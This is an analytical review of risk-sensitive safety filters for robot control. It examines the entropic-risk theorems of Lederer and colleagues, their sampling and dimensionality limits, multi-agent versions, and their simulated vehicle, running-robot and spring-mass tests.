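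For the round obstacle, the search is trivial because V depends only on the distance from the centre, but the threshold still depends closely on the model. The reported value of 48.87 at the obstacle's edge matches a vehicle that moves at most 0.01 units per step, with γ = 0.999. The article gives a speed limit of 0.1, at which V would be about 5.5 at the edge and at most 21 even at the centre. The simulation's threshold of 48.8 would then exclude nothing, so the simulation presumably used the lower speed.

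### Why risk-neutral training can be enough

Training the backup policy minimises the average of V over starting states and does not use the risk parameter β. Lederer and colleagues prove that the resulting policy still satisfies the entropic-risk condition for some β, under assumptions that involve four constants.

The main assumption is that some policy, which need not be the trained one, achieves

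V(x) ≤ θ₁c(x) + θ₂, with θ₁ < 1/(1 − γ).

If the cost stayed at its current level forever, V would be c(x)/(1 − γ), or 100 times the current cost at γ = 0.99. The policy has to keep V below that by a fixed proportion, apart from the offset θ₂. For example, a policy that reduces the cost by 1% per step has a V of about 50 times the current cost, so θ₁ is about 50 and no offset is needed. The offset allows for costs that noise would keep causing under any policy.

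The constants θ₃ and θ₄ give a lower limit, V(x) ≥ θ₃c(x) + θ₄, that must hold for every policy. The values θ₃ = 1 and θ₄ = 0 always work, because V includes the current cost and later costs are never negative. With these values, the last requirement is

ĉ > θ₂ / (1 − (1 − γ)θ₁).

Unsafe states must therefore be expensive compared with the offset. Multiplying every cost by ten doesn't help, since θ₂ also grows tenfold.

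The proof first shows that V falls. In every state, the trained backup policy has a V no higher than that of the policy in the main assumption, so its current cost is at least (V(x) − θ₂)/θ₁. Substituting this into Bellman's equation gives

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ ((1 − 1/θ₁)V(x) + θ₂/θ₁) / γ.

Because θ₁ is below 1/(1 − γ), the factor that multiplies V(x) is less than 1. The requirement on ĉ then ensures that the average next value of V stays below ξ̄ throughout the outer set. In this theorem, the fall in V that Curi and colleagues had assumed follows from the costs.

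The rest of the proof depends on β being small, because entropic risk is then close to the mean. If the mean is below ξ̄ by some margin, a small enough β keeps the risk below ξ̄ too. An inner threshold then fits between the risk and ξ̄, and δ is less than 1.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for every state at once, which a neural network can only approximate. Lederer and colleagues note that the proof can account for this error if unsafe states carry a larger penalty.

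### How weak the guarantee can be

The theorem proves only that some δ below 1 exists. Suppose γ is 0.99, θ₁ is 50, θ₂ is 1 and both ĉ and ξ̄ are 10. The assumptions hold comfortably, since ĉ only has to exceed 2. At the edge of the outer set, the proof shows that the average next value is at most 9.92, a fall of 0.08. If the next value has a normal distribution with that mean and a standard deviation of 1, the best possible bound is

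δ = exp(−0.08²/2) ≈ 0.997.

The certified probability of staying in the outer set for one step is therefore about 0.3%, while the true probability is about 53%. Certifying 99% would require a standard deviation below about 0.027. A good backup policy may reduce V much faster than the theorem requires, but the designer has to check this separately.

Risk-neutral training can also favour gambles that the filter later rejects. Suppose ξ̄ is 12 and the backup policy can choose between an action that certainly leads to V = 8.5 and one that leads to V = 7 with probability 95% and V = 30 with probability 5%. Training selects the gamble because its average is lower, at 8.15. But at β = 1 the gamble's entropic risk is about 27, which exceeds ξ̄, so the filter rejects it. The filter can still choose the certain action here, but a safer alternative may not always exist.

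### When the model stays the same

The proof relies on Bellman's equation, so it in effect assumes a new dynamics model at every step. But the algorithm uses a single model throughout each roll-out, just as the real system follows the same dynamics throughout.

In the earlier example with 100 models, the test missed a certain failure, but it can also reject a safe action. Suppose model j again leads from the start to state j but now keeps the system safe from there, while the other 99 models would lead from state j out of the safe set. The system reaches state j only if model j is the true one, so it never has an accident. V at the start is therefore 0 with the indicator cost, and Bellman's equation predicts an average next value of 0. But V at each numbered state averages over all 100 models, and at γ = 0.9 it is 0.891. With an inner threshold of 0.8, the test rejects a backup action that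 is safe under every model, so the theorem's guarantee that the backup action passes no longer holds.

The training method determines which V the filter uses. SAC updates its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next. If it pools data from several models, it in effect averages over the models again at every step. This fits the proof, but not a robot with one fixed mass. In the multi-agent paper, Lederer and colleagues trained both policies with proximal policy optimisation, then fitted V to 20,000 samples from roll-outs of 500 steps. Because the unknown parameter stayed fixed within each roll-out, a V fitted this way reflects a model that does not change between steps, but it does not necessarily satisfy the equation in the proof.

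### Solving the filter problem at each step

If the backup policy meets the risk condition throughout the outer set, the filter problem always has a solution there, because the filter can output the backup action. Any other action that passes the filter's test has the same bound on the chance of leaving the set. V measures what would happen if the backup policy took over after the next step, so the test checks whether an action leaves the system in a state the backup policy can handle. Lederer and colleagues use this argument to extend the one-step guarantee from the backup policy to the filtered policy.

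The filter also has to find the passing action closest to the nominal one. For the simulated running robot, it used the cross-entropy method, which draws candidate actions at random, then draws the next batch around those that scored best. At every control step, the filter ran five rounds of ten candidates and estimated each candidate's risk from 100 simulated systems. That makes 5,000 simulated transitions per control step, or 250,000 per second at 50 steps per second. Computers can run many of these in parallel, but 50 candidates are few for a robot with six motorised joints. The search may miss an action that passes, and it won't return the nominal action exactly unless the program tests that action separately.

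The robot's filter also used a soft constraint. It minimised the distance from the nominal action plus a fixed penalty for excess risk. This kind of filter always outputs an action, even after a violation has taken the system to a state where no action passes, and the penalty steers the system back towards safety. But it may also choose a failing action when a safe one exists. Suppose the penalty equals the excess risk. If the nominal action exceeds the limit by 0.5, it scores 0.5, while a passing action at a distance of 2 scores 2, so the filter chooses the nominal action even though it fails. The guarantee assumes a hard constraint, so it does not cover this choice.

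In the multi-agent paper, Lederer and colleagues use a different fallback. Each agent first looks for an action that meets the risk condition whatever the other agents do. If even one agent finds such an action, the whole group satisfies the condition. If none does, every agent chooses an action within a fixed distance of its backup action. Such an action always exists, and the group remains safe if the backup policy satisfies the risk condition with some margin and the distance is small enough. The distance can be calculated from the margin and from how sharply the dynamics and the barrier function can change, but Lederer and colleagues tuned it by hand to 0.05 in their simulations. An agent that knows none of these quantities can apply the backup action itself.

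### Letting the filter choose β and ξ

A fixed β can be unnecessarily strict in some states. The journal article therefore includes a version of the filter that chooses β and ξ together with the action. The designer specifies a desired one-step bound δ_d, and the filter solves

minimise ‖π*(x) − u‖ + λ|δ − δ_d| over u, β and ξ,

subject to R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ, ξ < ξ̄ and δ = exp(β(ξ − ξ̄)).

The weight λ sets how strongly the filter insists on the desired bound. If λ is large, the filter reaches δ_d wherever it can and otherwise gets as close as possible. An action can reach the desired bound if, for some β,

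R_β[V(x⁺)] + (1/β) log(1/δ_d) ≤ ξ̄.

The smallest value of the left-hand side over all β is a risk measure in its own right, the entropic value-at-risk.

Suppose the desired bound is 1%, ξ̄ is 12 and V(x⁺) is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, the best β is about 3, and an action can meet the bound if the mean of V(x⁺) is at most 8.97. With a standard deviation of 2, the best β is about 1.5 and the limit on the mean is 5.93. If β were fixed at 4, the limit would be almost as high in the first case, at 8.85, but only 2.85 in the second. The adaptive filter therefore restricts the nominal policy much less where the next state is uncertain.

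### Large exponentials

Entropic risk requires the average of exp(βV), which can exceed the largest number a computer can store. On the running robot, Lederer and colleagues used inner thresholds of 605 and above. In single-precision arithmetic, common in neural networks, the exponential overflows once βV exceeds about 88.7. A β of 0.1 is still safe at V = 605, but a β of 0.15 is not. The remedy is to subtract the largest sampled value V_max before taking exponentials and add it back at the end:

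R_β[V] = V_max + (1/β) log E[exp(β(V − V_max))].

This changes nothing mathematically, and no exponent is above zero.

The problem is much harder when an agent has to learn exponential values during training. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained value functions for balancing a pole on a cart, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. They used rewards instead of costs, so a negative β meant risk aversion. When the network represented exponential values directly, its estimates and gradients nearly vanished for negative β and, for positive β, were orders of magnitude larger than in ordinary training. The agent learned the task at only one of the four settings.

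They let the network represent the logarithm of the exponential value, and they normalise and clip the gradients. With these changes, the agent learned an optimal policy at all four settings. The safety filter avoids most of this difficulty because V is an ordinary expected value, and the filter computes the exponential only when it tests an action. It therefore needs only the simple subtraction, but it still has to estimate the average from samples.

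### Rare outcomes and small samples

The earlier action has a 1% chance of leading to V = 10 and a 99% chance of leading to V = 0. At β = 1, its entropic risk is 5.4, so a filter with an inner threshold of 1 should reject it. But if the filter estimates the risk from 100 independent samples, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that every sample has V = 0. The estimated risk is then zero, and the filter accepts the action.

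| Samples | Chance of missing the bad outcome | Estimated risk if it occurs once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 90% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 37% | 5.4 |
| 300 | 5% | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3.1 |

The running robot's filter used 100 samples, and the filters in the multi-agent simulations used only 5. With so few samples, the estimate jumps between zero and a value well above the true risk.

Granados and Pacheco note that the logarithm biases sample estimates of entropic risk. The bias is downward when β is positive. In the example with 100 samples, the estimate averages about 3.6 instead of 5.4. Removing the logarithm would make the estimate unbiased but would not change the filter's decision, because comparing the average of exp(βV) with exp(βξ) is the same test. The filter would still accept the action 37% of the time.

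Searching for an action can make this worse. Suppose ten candidates all carry this hidden 1% risk. If the filter draws separate samples for each, the chance that at least one appears safe is about 99%, and the filter selects that candidate if it is the closest to the nominal action. If the filter uses the same samples for every candidate, the chance stays at 37%. But if it also reuses those samples throughout a run, a dangerous body mass missing from them at the start stays missing until the end.

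When the samples miss an outcome, adapting β can produce a false certificate. If every sample has V = 0, the estimated risk is zero at every β, so the filter can make δ arbitrarily small by raising β. Errors in V can also make the certificate false. If the network underestimates every possible next value by 0.5, the bound at β = 4 should be about seven times what the filter calculates.

A cautious filter could add a margin for outcomes it has not sampled. If n samples contain no bad outcome, the probability of one is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In the example, the action passes only if that probability is below about 0.008%. Even if the designer knows that V can't exceed 10, the filter would need about 38,000 samples without a bad outcome to accept an action. That is nearly 400 times as many as the running robot's filter used.

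When the uncertainty comes from one known parameter, such as body mass, the filter can evaluate V on a grid of masses that includes the extremes, instead of sampling randomly, and weight each result by the probability of that mass. With many uncertain parameters, a grid becomes too large. The designer can then use importance sampling, which means sampling dangerous models more often and reducing their weight in the average to compensate. This works only if the designer already has some idea which models are dangerous.

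## What if part of the uncertainty has no known probabilities?

Entropic risk is an average, so a filter can calculate it only for quantities with a known probability distribution. A designer may know the maximum strength of a crosswind but not how often it gets that strong. A robot that shares a workspace with another robot usually has no distribution for the other's next move. In both cases, Lederer and colleagues average over the quantities with known probabilities and assume the worst about the rest.

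### A disturbance with a known limit

In the journal article, Lederer and colleagues assume only that the size of the disturbance ω never exceeds a known limit ω̄. The disturbance may be constant, random or chosen by an opponent who watches the system. They can't average over it without known probabilities, so they define V for an imaginary system in which the disturbance is always zero and average only over the possible laws of motion. This V may underestimate the true cost, but that does no harm because V is used only to mark out a region without unsafe states, and the filter checks separately that the real system stays there.

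The check relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let L_f be the constant for the effect of the disturbance on the next state, and L_V the constant for V. The disturbance then moves the next state by at most L_f·ω̄, which raises V by at most L_V·L_f·ω̄. The filter subtracts this allowance from the inner threshold, so an action passes if

R_β[V(x̂⁺)] ≤ ξ − L_V·L_f·ω̄,

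where x̂⁺ is the next state without the disturbance.

In the example of the vehicle passing a round obstacle, the threshold is 48.87 at the obstacle's edge, and V changes by about 95 per unit of distance near the edge. If a crosswind can push the vehicle by up to 0.005 units per step, the allowance is about 0.48, which keeps the vehicle about 0.005 units further away. The vehicle moves 0.01 units per step, so the backup policy can always regain that distance. A crosswind of up to 0.02 units per step would need an allowance of 1.9, but the backup policy lowers V by only about 0.95 per step, so no action would pass the filter at the obstacle's edge.

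The allowance is exact if V rises at the same rate everywhere and the disturbance can push in the direction of the rise. Otherwise, it applies the steepest slope of V to the whole region. Lederer and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small disturbances and nearly linear dynamics. They did not simulate it with a nonzero disturbance.

### One guarantee for all states and all time

If the noise is unbounded, a filter cannot guarantee safety over unlimited time, because the risk recurs at every step. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes a system in which even the best action leaves at least a 30% chance of failure at each step. If the disturbance is bounded, the filter can account for the largest possible disturbance in advance. Only the law of motion is then random, and it stays the same throughout the run.

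Lederer and colleagues use this to bound the probability that, under the true law of motion, no disturbance can move the system out of the outer set from any state in it. If the law has this property, the system never leaves the set. The proof has four steps.

1. Place a grid of N points so that every state in the outer set lies within a distance τ of a grid point.
2. At each grid point, use the exponential bound from the one-step proof to limit the probability that V(x̂⁺) is too high.
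3. Add up these N probabilities. The sum is an upper limit on the probability that at least one grid point fails.
4. Use the Lipschitz constants to extend the result from the grid points to the states between them.

The last step uses up part of the margin ξ̄ − ξ. If L_x limits how fast the next state changes with the current one, V(x̂⁺) can be higher than at the nearest grid point by up to L_V·L_x·τ. The designer sets aside a fraction η of the margin for this, and the rest remains in the exponent:

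δ = N · exp(−β(1 − η)(ξ̄ − ξ)).

A larger η allows a coarser grid but weakens the exponential, so the designer chooses the η that gives the smallest δ. The filter never has to build the grid. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), the source of the article's formula for N, describes it as a virtual grid for analysis.

The guarantee also holds when the unknown model stays the same over time, because the proof draws the law of motion only once. In the earlier example with 100 models, each numbered state fails under one model. The risks over those states add up to 100%, so the method correctly gives no guarantee. But the sum can also be far too pessimistic. In the earlier case where a single model is dangerous everywhere, the true risk is 1%, but the sum counts that model's risk again at every grid point.

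Lederer and colleagues extend the guarantee from the backup policy to the filtered policy, but the proof assumes that the next state changes smoothly with the current one. This assumption can fail because a filter's output can jump. For example, the filter might steer a vehicle to the left of an obstacle, but to the right if the vehicle were a millimetre to one side. A grid over both states and actions would solve this problem by covering every action the filter could choose, as the error limits of Curi and colleagues already do.

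The Lipschitz constants also have to hold for the true law of motion. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) derives such constants from a Gaussian process, but they hold only with high probability, so the designer has to add their failure probability to δ.

### The cost of dimension

For a set of diameter D in d dimensions, the article uses the bound

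N ≤ (D√d / 2τ)^d.

With a diameter of 2 and τ = 0.1, this gives 200 grid points in two dimensions. The simulated running robot has 17 observed quantities, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documentation, and in 17 dimensions the bound is about 3 × 10²⁷. δ is below 1 only if β(1 − η)(ξ̄ − ξ) exceeds ln N, which is 5.3 in two dimensions and 63 in 17. Adding the robot's six joint controls to the grid would raise the 63 to 89 for the same diameter and spacing.

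Refining the grid increases the logarithm much less than adding dimensions does. Halving τ adds only about 1.4 in two dimensions and about 12 in 17 dimensions. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* notes that its own error bound also grows only logarithmically as the grid gets finer, so cautious estimates of the Lipschitz constants loosen the bound only slightly.

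The designer can't simply raise β to make up for a large N, because the risk rises with β. Suppose ξ̄ is 12, L_V is 5, L_x is 2 and the allowance for the disturbance is 0.5. The outer set has a diameter of 2, and model uncertainty gives V(x̂⁺) a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the highest mean of V(x̂⁺) at which the designer can certify 99% safety, with the best choice of β, ξ and η.

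| Guarantee | Highest mean of V(x̂⁺) |
|---|---|
| One step, any number of dimensions | 10.0 |
| Unlimited time, 2 dimensions | 8.7 |
| Unlimited time, 17 dimensions | 4.7 |

The condition must hold even at the edge of the outer set, where V is 12, so in 17 dimensions the backup policy would have to reduce V to 4.7 in a single step. Since V changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the system would have to move almost 1.5 units across a set only 2 units wide. Few physical systems move that far in one control step.

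### What the training theorem requires

Lederer and colleagues also prove that risk-neutral training can produce a backup policy with this stronger guarantee. The theorem depends on υ, the average distance between the next state under a randomly drawn model and the mean prediction of all models. The proof bounds the risk by

R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ E[V(x⁺)] + 2·L_V·υ·exp(βV̄),

where V̄ is an upper limit on V in the outer set. The grid requires a large β, and the last term grows exponentially with β.

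The earlier training example, with γ = 0.99, θ₁ = 50, θ₂ = 1 and ĉ = ξ̄ = 10, shows how demanding this is. The average of V falls by about 0.08 in one step from the edge of the outer set, and the theorem allows half of that, 0.04, for model uncertainty and the disturbance combined. With 200 grid points and η = 0.5, the proof requires a β of about 262, so exp(βV̄) is about 10¹¹³⁹. If L_V is 1, υ must be below 10⁻¹¹⁴⁰, even without any disturbance. With only two grid points, υ would still have to be below 10⁻⁷⁶.

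No learned model is that accurate, but the policy may still be safe. If V(x⁺) were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, its true risk at β = 262 would exceed the mean by only 0.013, which is within the 0.04. The theorem shows only that training can succeed in principle, so the designer has to measure the trained policy's risk and put it directly into the grid formula.

### Agents that choose at the same time

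In the multi-agent paper by Lederer and colleagues, a group of M agents, such as robots that carry an object together, has no time to exchange planned actions. A central computer could run a single filter that chooses all the actions together and applies the paper's risk condition directly. But no agent can check the condition alone, because V describes the whole group and the risk depends on everyone's actions. Engineers can often divide a barrier condition among the agents in continuous time, but generally not in discrete time.

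Each agent therefore assumes that the others will take the most dangerous actions available to them. Its own action passes if the condition holds even then:

max R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ̄ − ε − αh(x),

where the maximum runs over all the other agents' actions. This resembles the treatment of a bounded disturbance, but it uses the effect of those actions in the current state instead of a single Lipschitz allowance for all states. Noise and model uncertainty still enter through the risk average.

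Suppose two carts, each with its own safety filter, face each other on a track and have to stay at least 0.5 metres apart. Each can move up to 0.2 metres per step, and there is no noise. At a gap of 1 metre, neither filter intervenes, because the gap would still be 0.6 metres if both carts moved forward by 0.2. At a gap of 0.6 metres, each filter has to allow for the other cart advancing by 0.2 metres, so it makes its own cart back off by at least 0.1. Both carts back off and the gap grows to at least 0.8 metres, although they could safely have stood still.

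If a wall prevents one cart from backing off, that cart has no action that passes its filter. But the other cart can still back off, which keeps the gap wide enough whatever the first cart does. In a group of any size, one agent that can do this is enough. If both carts have walls behind them, neither has an action that passes.

### Staying near the backup policy

Standing still would be safe for the two trapped carts, provided that both did it. The fallback of Lederer and colleagues uses this idea. It assumes that the backup policy satisfies a stricter version of the condition, with constants ᾱ and ε̄ that are larger than the required α and ε. This leaves a margin of

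Δ(x) = (ᾱ − α)h(x) + ε̄ − ε.

The agents share the margin equally, and each may deviate from its backup action by at most

Δ(x) / (M·L_h·L_u).

Here L_u limits how much an agent's action can change its next state, and L_h limits how much a change in the state can change h. Each agent's deviation therefore uses up at most 1/M of the margin, so the M deviations together can't exceed it. In the example, the backup action is to stand still, which leaves a margin of 0.1 metres when the gap is 0.6 metres. Each cart may then move forward by 0.05 metres, and the gap stays at or above 0.5 metres.

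The permitted deviation shrinks as the group grows. For the same margin, it is half as large in a group of four as in a group of two. The limit can also restrict actions far from danger, where large deviations would be harmless. Lederer and colleagues therefore use this filter only where the worst-case filter finds no action. Each agent can switch filters without knowing what the others have found, because either one agent's action that passes the worst-case filter or the shared margin protects the group.

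If an agent misses an action that would pass, it stays near its backup action and the proof still holds. Accepting an action that should fail is dangerous, because the other agents may be relying on this agent to stay near its backup action. A filter can easily make this error when it uses only five samples per risk estimate, as in the published simulations.

### Safety over many steps

The multi-agent guarantee depends mainly on exp(−βε), which bounds the chance of leaving the outer set at each step after the first. With β = 10 and ε = 0.5, this bound is about 0.7% per step. Over 100 steps, it grows to 49%, even if the system starts far from the edge. Keeping the 100-step bound below 1% at the same β would require an ε of about 0.92.

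The bound also has the same problem with persistent models, because it multiplies one-step probabilities. The grid argument would avoid this, but the multi-agent paper doesn't use it. Each agent in the simulations has two state variables, so four agents would already require an eight-dimensional grid.

Other researchers bound the probability of staying safe over K steps for systems whose noise has a known distribution. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) starts from the risk-neutral barrier condition and uses martingale theory to bound the chance that the system crosses a certain level at any time during the K steps. This method bounds the risk over the whole path at once instead of multiplying one-step bounds. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) modify the barrier function so that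 the controller keeps the system safe for a finite number of steps with a probability the designer chooses. They tested their method in simulation and on a four-legged robot.

### Two agents pulling a mass

In their first simulation, Lederer and colleagues connected two agents to a mass by springs. The mass moves only when the agents pull it. The task is to bring all three to position 1.75 while keeping each between −2 and 2. The simulation draws a parameter θ from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run, and spring stiffness is proportional to θ². Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 also affects every position and velocity.

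Under the nominal policy, the agents overshot the target to pull the mass along and often crossed the limit at 2. With β = 1 and a threshold of 5, the distributed filter slowed them down and, based on 20 runs, kept them within the limits with high probability. The worst-case filter usually found an action. It failed mainly when an agent came close to the limit, and the near-backup filter then took over.

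Lederer and colleagues also compared the distributed filter with the centralised filter from their 2023 paper over a range of thresholds. The two had very similar rewards and numbers of violations. At low thresholds, both filters changed the nominal behaviour considerably. Violations increased steadily as the threshold rose, but even at fairly high thresholds the filters prevented many violations while barely reducing reward. Lederer and colleagues attribute the wide variation in results between runs to a few runs with θ near zero. In about 8% of draws, θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The springs are then less than 1% as stiff as at θ = 1, so the agents have little control over the mass.

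The close match suggests that worst-case reasoning costs little here, but each agent had only one other agent's actions to guard against.

The threshold of 5 may also be too high for the guarantee to hold. The cost is an average over the three bodies, so one body outside the limits adds at most 1/3 per step, and V needs at least 15 such steps to reach 5. If the backup policy can bring that body back sooner and no other costs arise, the unsafe state has a V below 5 and the filter treats it as safe. With a cost of at least 1/6 in every unsafe state, the rule from the one-step proof would guarantee safety only for thresholds below 1/6.

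### Two to four agents on a line

The second simulation places two, three or four agents on a line. Each tries to reach the origin while staying at least 0.2 units from the others, so they can't all reach it exactly. Position noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and for two agents 0.3 units apart, noise alone has about a 24% chance of bringing them too close at the next step. An unknown drift of θ·sin(x) also moves the agents, with θ drawn anew for each run. The drift is often much stronger than the agents' own motion, since a velocity of 1 moves an agent by only 0.01 units per step.

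Over 10 runs from random starting positions, Lederer and colleagues found fewer violations as β increased, whatever the number of agents. The tracking error, measured as the mean squared distance from the target, hardly changed with β for two and three agents but increased with β for four.

Violations also became more frequent as the group grew. Lederer and colleagues attribute this to random starting positions being more likely to lead to violations in a larger group, and to the problem becoming much harder with a fourth agent. Adding the fourth agent doubles the number of pairs that can collide, from three to six. For four agents, they trained the network for V on 100,000 samples instead of 20,000.

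They also present the filter as an approximation of two common baselines, a risk-neutral filter at the low end of the range of β and a worst-case filter at the high end. The comparison is fair at the low end. At the high end, a filter with five samples can only find the worst of those five, and a new draw from the same distribution has a one-in-six chance of being worse than all of them. A real worst-case filter would be much more cautious. In this simulation it would find no safe action, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit.

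### Larger groups and uncooperative agents

Lederer and colleagues consider their filter suitable only for small groups. Every agent has to know the state of the whole group, and the computation needed to find the other agents' worst actions grows quickly with the group's size. If a filter tried 10 possible actions for each of the other agents, then for every action its own agent might take, it would have to check 10 combinations in a group of two and 1,000 in a group of four. They plan to develop versions that don't need the full state.

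The worst-case filter works alongside agents that don't run a filter, such as human drivers, as long as their possible actions are known. The near-backup filter does not, because it relies on every agent following the same rule. In *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different method for such mixed groups. Each controlled agent estimates the states of the others and uses the estimates to form its own version of the shared barrier condition. An adaptive parameter makes this version strict enough that satisfying it also satisfies the original condition. Peng and colleagues prove that the group stays safe among uncontrollable agents with uncertain behaviour, and illustrate the method in a simulation.

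## What did the single-agent simulations show?

Lederer and colleagues tested the single-agent filter on two simulated systems, a vehicle that must pass an obstacle and a running robot. The vehicle example appears only in the 2025 journal article and illustrates how the filter handles uncertainty that acts in one direction. The robot test, first published in the 2023 conference paper, measures how β and ξ affect safety and reward.

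### Five controllers for one vehicle

The vehicle is a point that chooses a speed and a heading at each step. Its target lies 2.5 units to the left of the centre of a round obstacle with radius 1. The nominal policy drives the vehicle straight towards the target, and the backup policy drives it straight away from the obstacle's centre. The example involves no learning, because Lederer and colleagues could work out both policies and V by hand.

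They compared these two policies with three filters. The first filter uses an exact model and an inner threshold of 48.8, just below the value of V at the obstacle's edge. The other two allow for an unknown vertical push of (1 + v)ζ per step, where v is the vehicle's speed and ζ is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. The second lowers ξ to 15, a common way to make a barrier function robust. The third includes the push in its model and applies entropic risk with β = 10.

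The table adds the approximate clearance each filter requires, calculated from V. The calculation uses a speed of 0.01 units per step and γ = 0.999, which match the reported threshold. It also assumes ξ = 48.8 for the risk-averse filter, since the article gives no separate value.

| Controller | Clearance above and below | Clearance at the sides | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | none | none | reaches the target quickly, often through the obstacle |
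| Backup policy | not applicable | not applicable | avoids the obstacle but ignores the target |
| Filter with exact model | almost 0 | almost 0 | passes close to the obstacle and heads for the target |
| Tightened filter, ξ = 15 | 0.45 | 0.45 | keeps away on all sides |
| Risk-averse filter, β = 10 | 0.49 | almost 0 | keeps away only above and below |

The risk-averse filter treats the directions differently because it calculates V after the push. If the vehicle is 0.3 units above the obstacle, a downward push of 0.5 would put it inside, where V is about 70, and at β = 10 such outcomes dominate the risk. Beside the obstacle, the same push moves the vehicle along the edge, which curves away from it. A vehicle that starts at the edge ends up 1.12 units from the centre instead of 1, so V falls and the push adds nothing to the risk.

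### What the vehicle example leaves open

Lederer and colleagues conclude that risk aversion makes the filter much less conservative. But the risk-averse filter has a model of the push as well as a high β, and the other filter has neither. A risk-neutral filter with the same model would also treat the directions differently, so the model determines where the margin is. The width of the margin depends on β. The risk-neutral filter would require a clearance of only about 0.04 above and below, and a real push would carry a vehicle waiting there into the obstacle about 46% of the time, compared with less than 1% at a clearance of 0.49.

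The example also provides little evidence about moderate risk aversion. V changes by about 95 per unit of distance near the edge, so β = 10 makes the filter almost worst-case.

In this task, the less conservative filter saves hardly any distance, because the vehicle has to pass above or below the obstacle, where both filters require a similar clearance. If the vehicle starts three units to the right of the obstacle's centre, the shortest permitted route to the target is about 6.3 units with either filter.

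The push existed only in the filter's model. Lederer and colleagues ran the tightened filter on a vehicle that followed the exact dynamics, and apparently did the same with the risk-averse filter. The example therefore shows where each filter leaves a margin, but not whether the margin prevents collisions. A real push could carry the vehicle into the strip just above the obstacle, where it is too slow for any action to pass the risk-averse test, so the safety guarantee would not apply.

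Anyone who repeats the example also has to decide how to measure the distance between two actions. The article defines an action as a speed and a heading, and the filter minimises the ordinary distance between such pairs. Stopping then changes the action by only 0.01, while a turn of 30 degrees changes it by 0.52 radians. If this were implemented literally, the agent would usually stop at the obstacle instead of steering round it. The published trajectories go round it, so the simulation presumably measured the distance between the resulting movements in the plane.

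### A running robot with a speed limit

The second test uses Half-Cheetah, a standard benchmark in which a two-dimensional, cat-like robot with six motorised joints learns to run. The reward favours speed and penalises effort. Lederer and colleagues added a speed limit of 2, so the nominal policy's goal conflicts directly with safety. The safety cost is the robot's velocity plus 10, so it is non-negative at velocities of −10 and above. The backup policy minimises this cost by running backwards.

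Both policies were trained with soft actor-critic for 400 iterations of 1,000 steps each, using ten randomly drawn body masses. The mass varies around its default value with a standard deviation of 0.1, but neither paper gives a unit, so it isn't clear how large the variation is relative to the robot's weight.

| | 2023 paper | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Values of β | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 |
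| Inner threshold ξ | 521 to about 526 | 605 to about 615 |
| Length of a run | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| Random seeds per setting | 3 | 5 |
| Comparison | nominal policy | nominal policy and a predictive filter |

The thresholds are so high because the constant 10 in the cost adds up over time. Neither paper confirms the value of γ, but if it was 0.99, a common choice, the constant alone adds 1,000 to V. A V of 605 would then correspond to a steady backward speed of about 4.

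In both versions, raising ξ led to more violations of the speed limit and a higher average reward, while raising β lowered both. The papers show these results only as curves, with violations on a scale of 0 to 100. The 2025 version's curves also show how much the results varied between simulations.

At high ξ and low β in the 2023 test, the robot broke the speed limit about as often with the filter as under the nominal policy, but it earned a much lower reward. Lederer and colleagues infer that the filter still made the violations smaller. This is plausible because the reward depends mainly on speed, but the paper does not report the speeds.

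In the standard benchmark, the reward per step is the forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a robot that always obeys the speed limit can't average a reward above 2. Even a perfect filter would reduce the reward of a faster nominal policy. Because speed and safety conflict here, the test shows that a designer can trade speed for fewer violations, but it doesn't show how much a filter interferes when the task can be done safely.

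### Does β do anything that ξ cannot?

Lederer and colleagues note that lowering β and raising ξ have similar effects in this test. They attribute the effect of β to model uncertainty that does not depend on the state, which makes the two parameters nearly interchangeable.

Suppose the next state's V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, whatever the current state. The risk then exceeds the mean by 0.125 at β = 0.01 and by 1.25 at β = 0.1, so raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 has the same effect as lowering ξ by 1.125. A risk-neutral filter with a suitable threshold would accept and reject the same actions.

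β becomes useful in its own right when some actions or states are more uncertain than others. A high β then makes the filter stricter only where the uncertainty is large, as in the vehicle example. A robot test of this advantage would need uncertainty that varies between states, such as a patch of slippery ground. It would also have to compare the rewards of filters with the same number of violations. The published curves plot reward and violations separately against ξ, which makes this comparison difficult.

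### Why the violations don't test the guarantee

The guarantee doesn't cover the soft constraints that the robot's filter used, so the number of violations in the simulation doesn't show whether the guarantee holds.

The papers also do not report the outer threshold ξ̄ or the bound δ for the robot. A rough calculation suggests that the bound would have been weak. The cost at the speed limit is 12, so the formula for the outer threshold gives 12 + γ min V. If γ was 0.99 and the lowest V was about 600, this is 606, only 6 above the lowest V. The inner threshold can't be below the lowest V, so the gap between the thresholds is at most 6. At β = 0.1, the best possible bound is then

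δ = exp(−0.1 × 6) ≈ 0.55.

Certifying a 1% chance of leaving the outer set would require a gap of 46. A numerical search might find a higher outer threshold than the formula does, but neither paper reports such a search for the robot. The more cautious rule of choosing ξ̄ below the cost of an unsafe state doesn't help here, because it would put ξ̄ below 12 and exclude every state with a V near 600.

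### The comparison with a predictive filter

For the 2025 article, Lederer and colleagues adapted an existing model predictive controller into a predictive safety filter. It plans ten steps ahead and adds a penalty, weighted by 10,000, for exceeding the speed limit during those steps. It had about as many violations as the risk-sensitive filter with high β and high ξ, but its average reward was lower.

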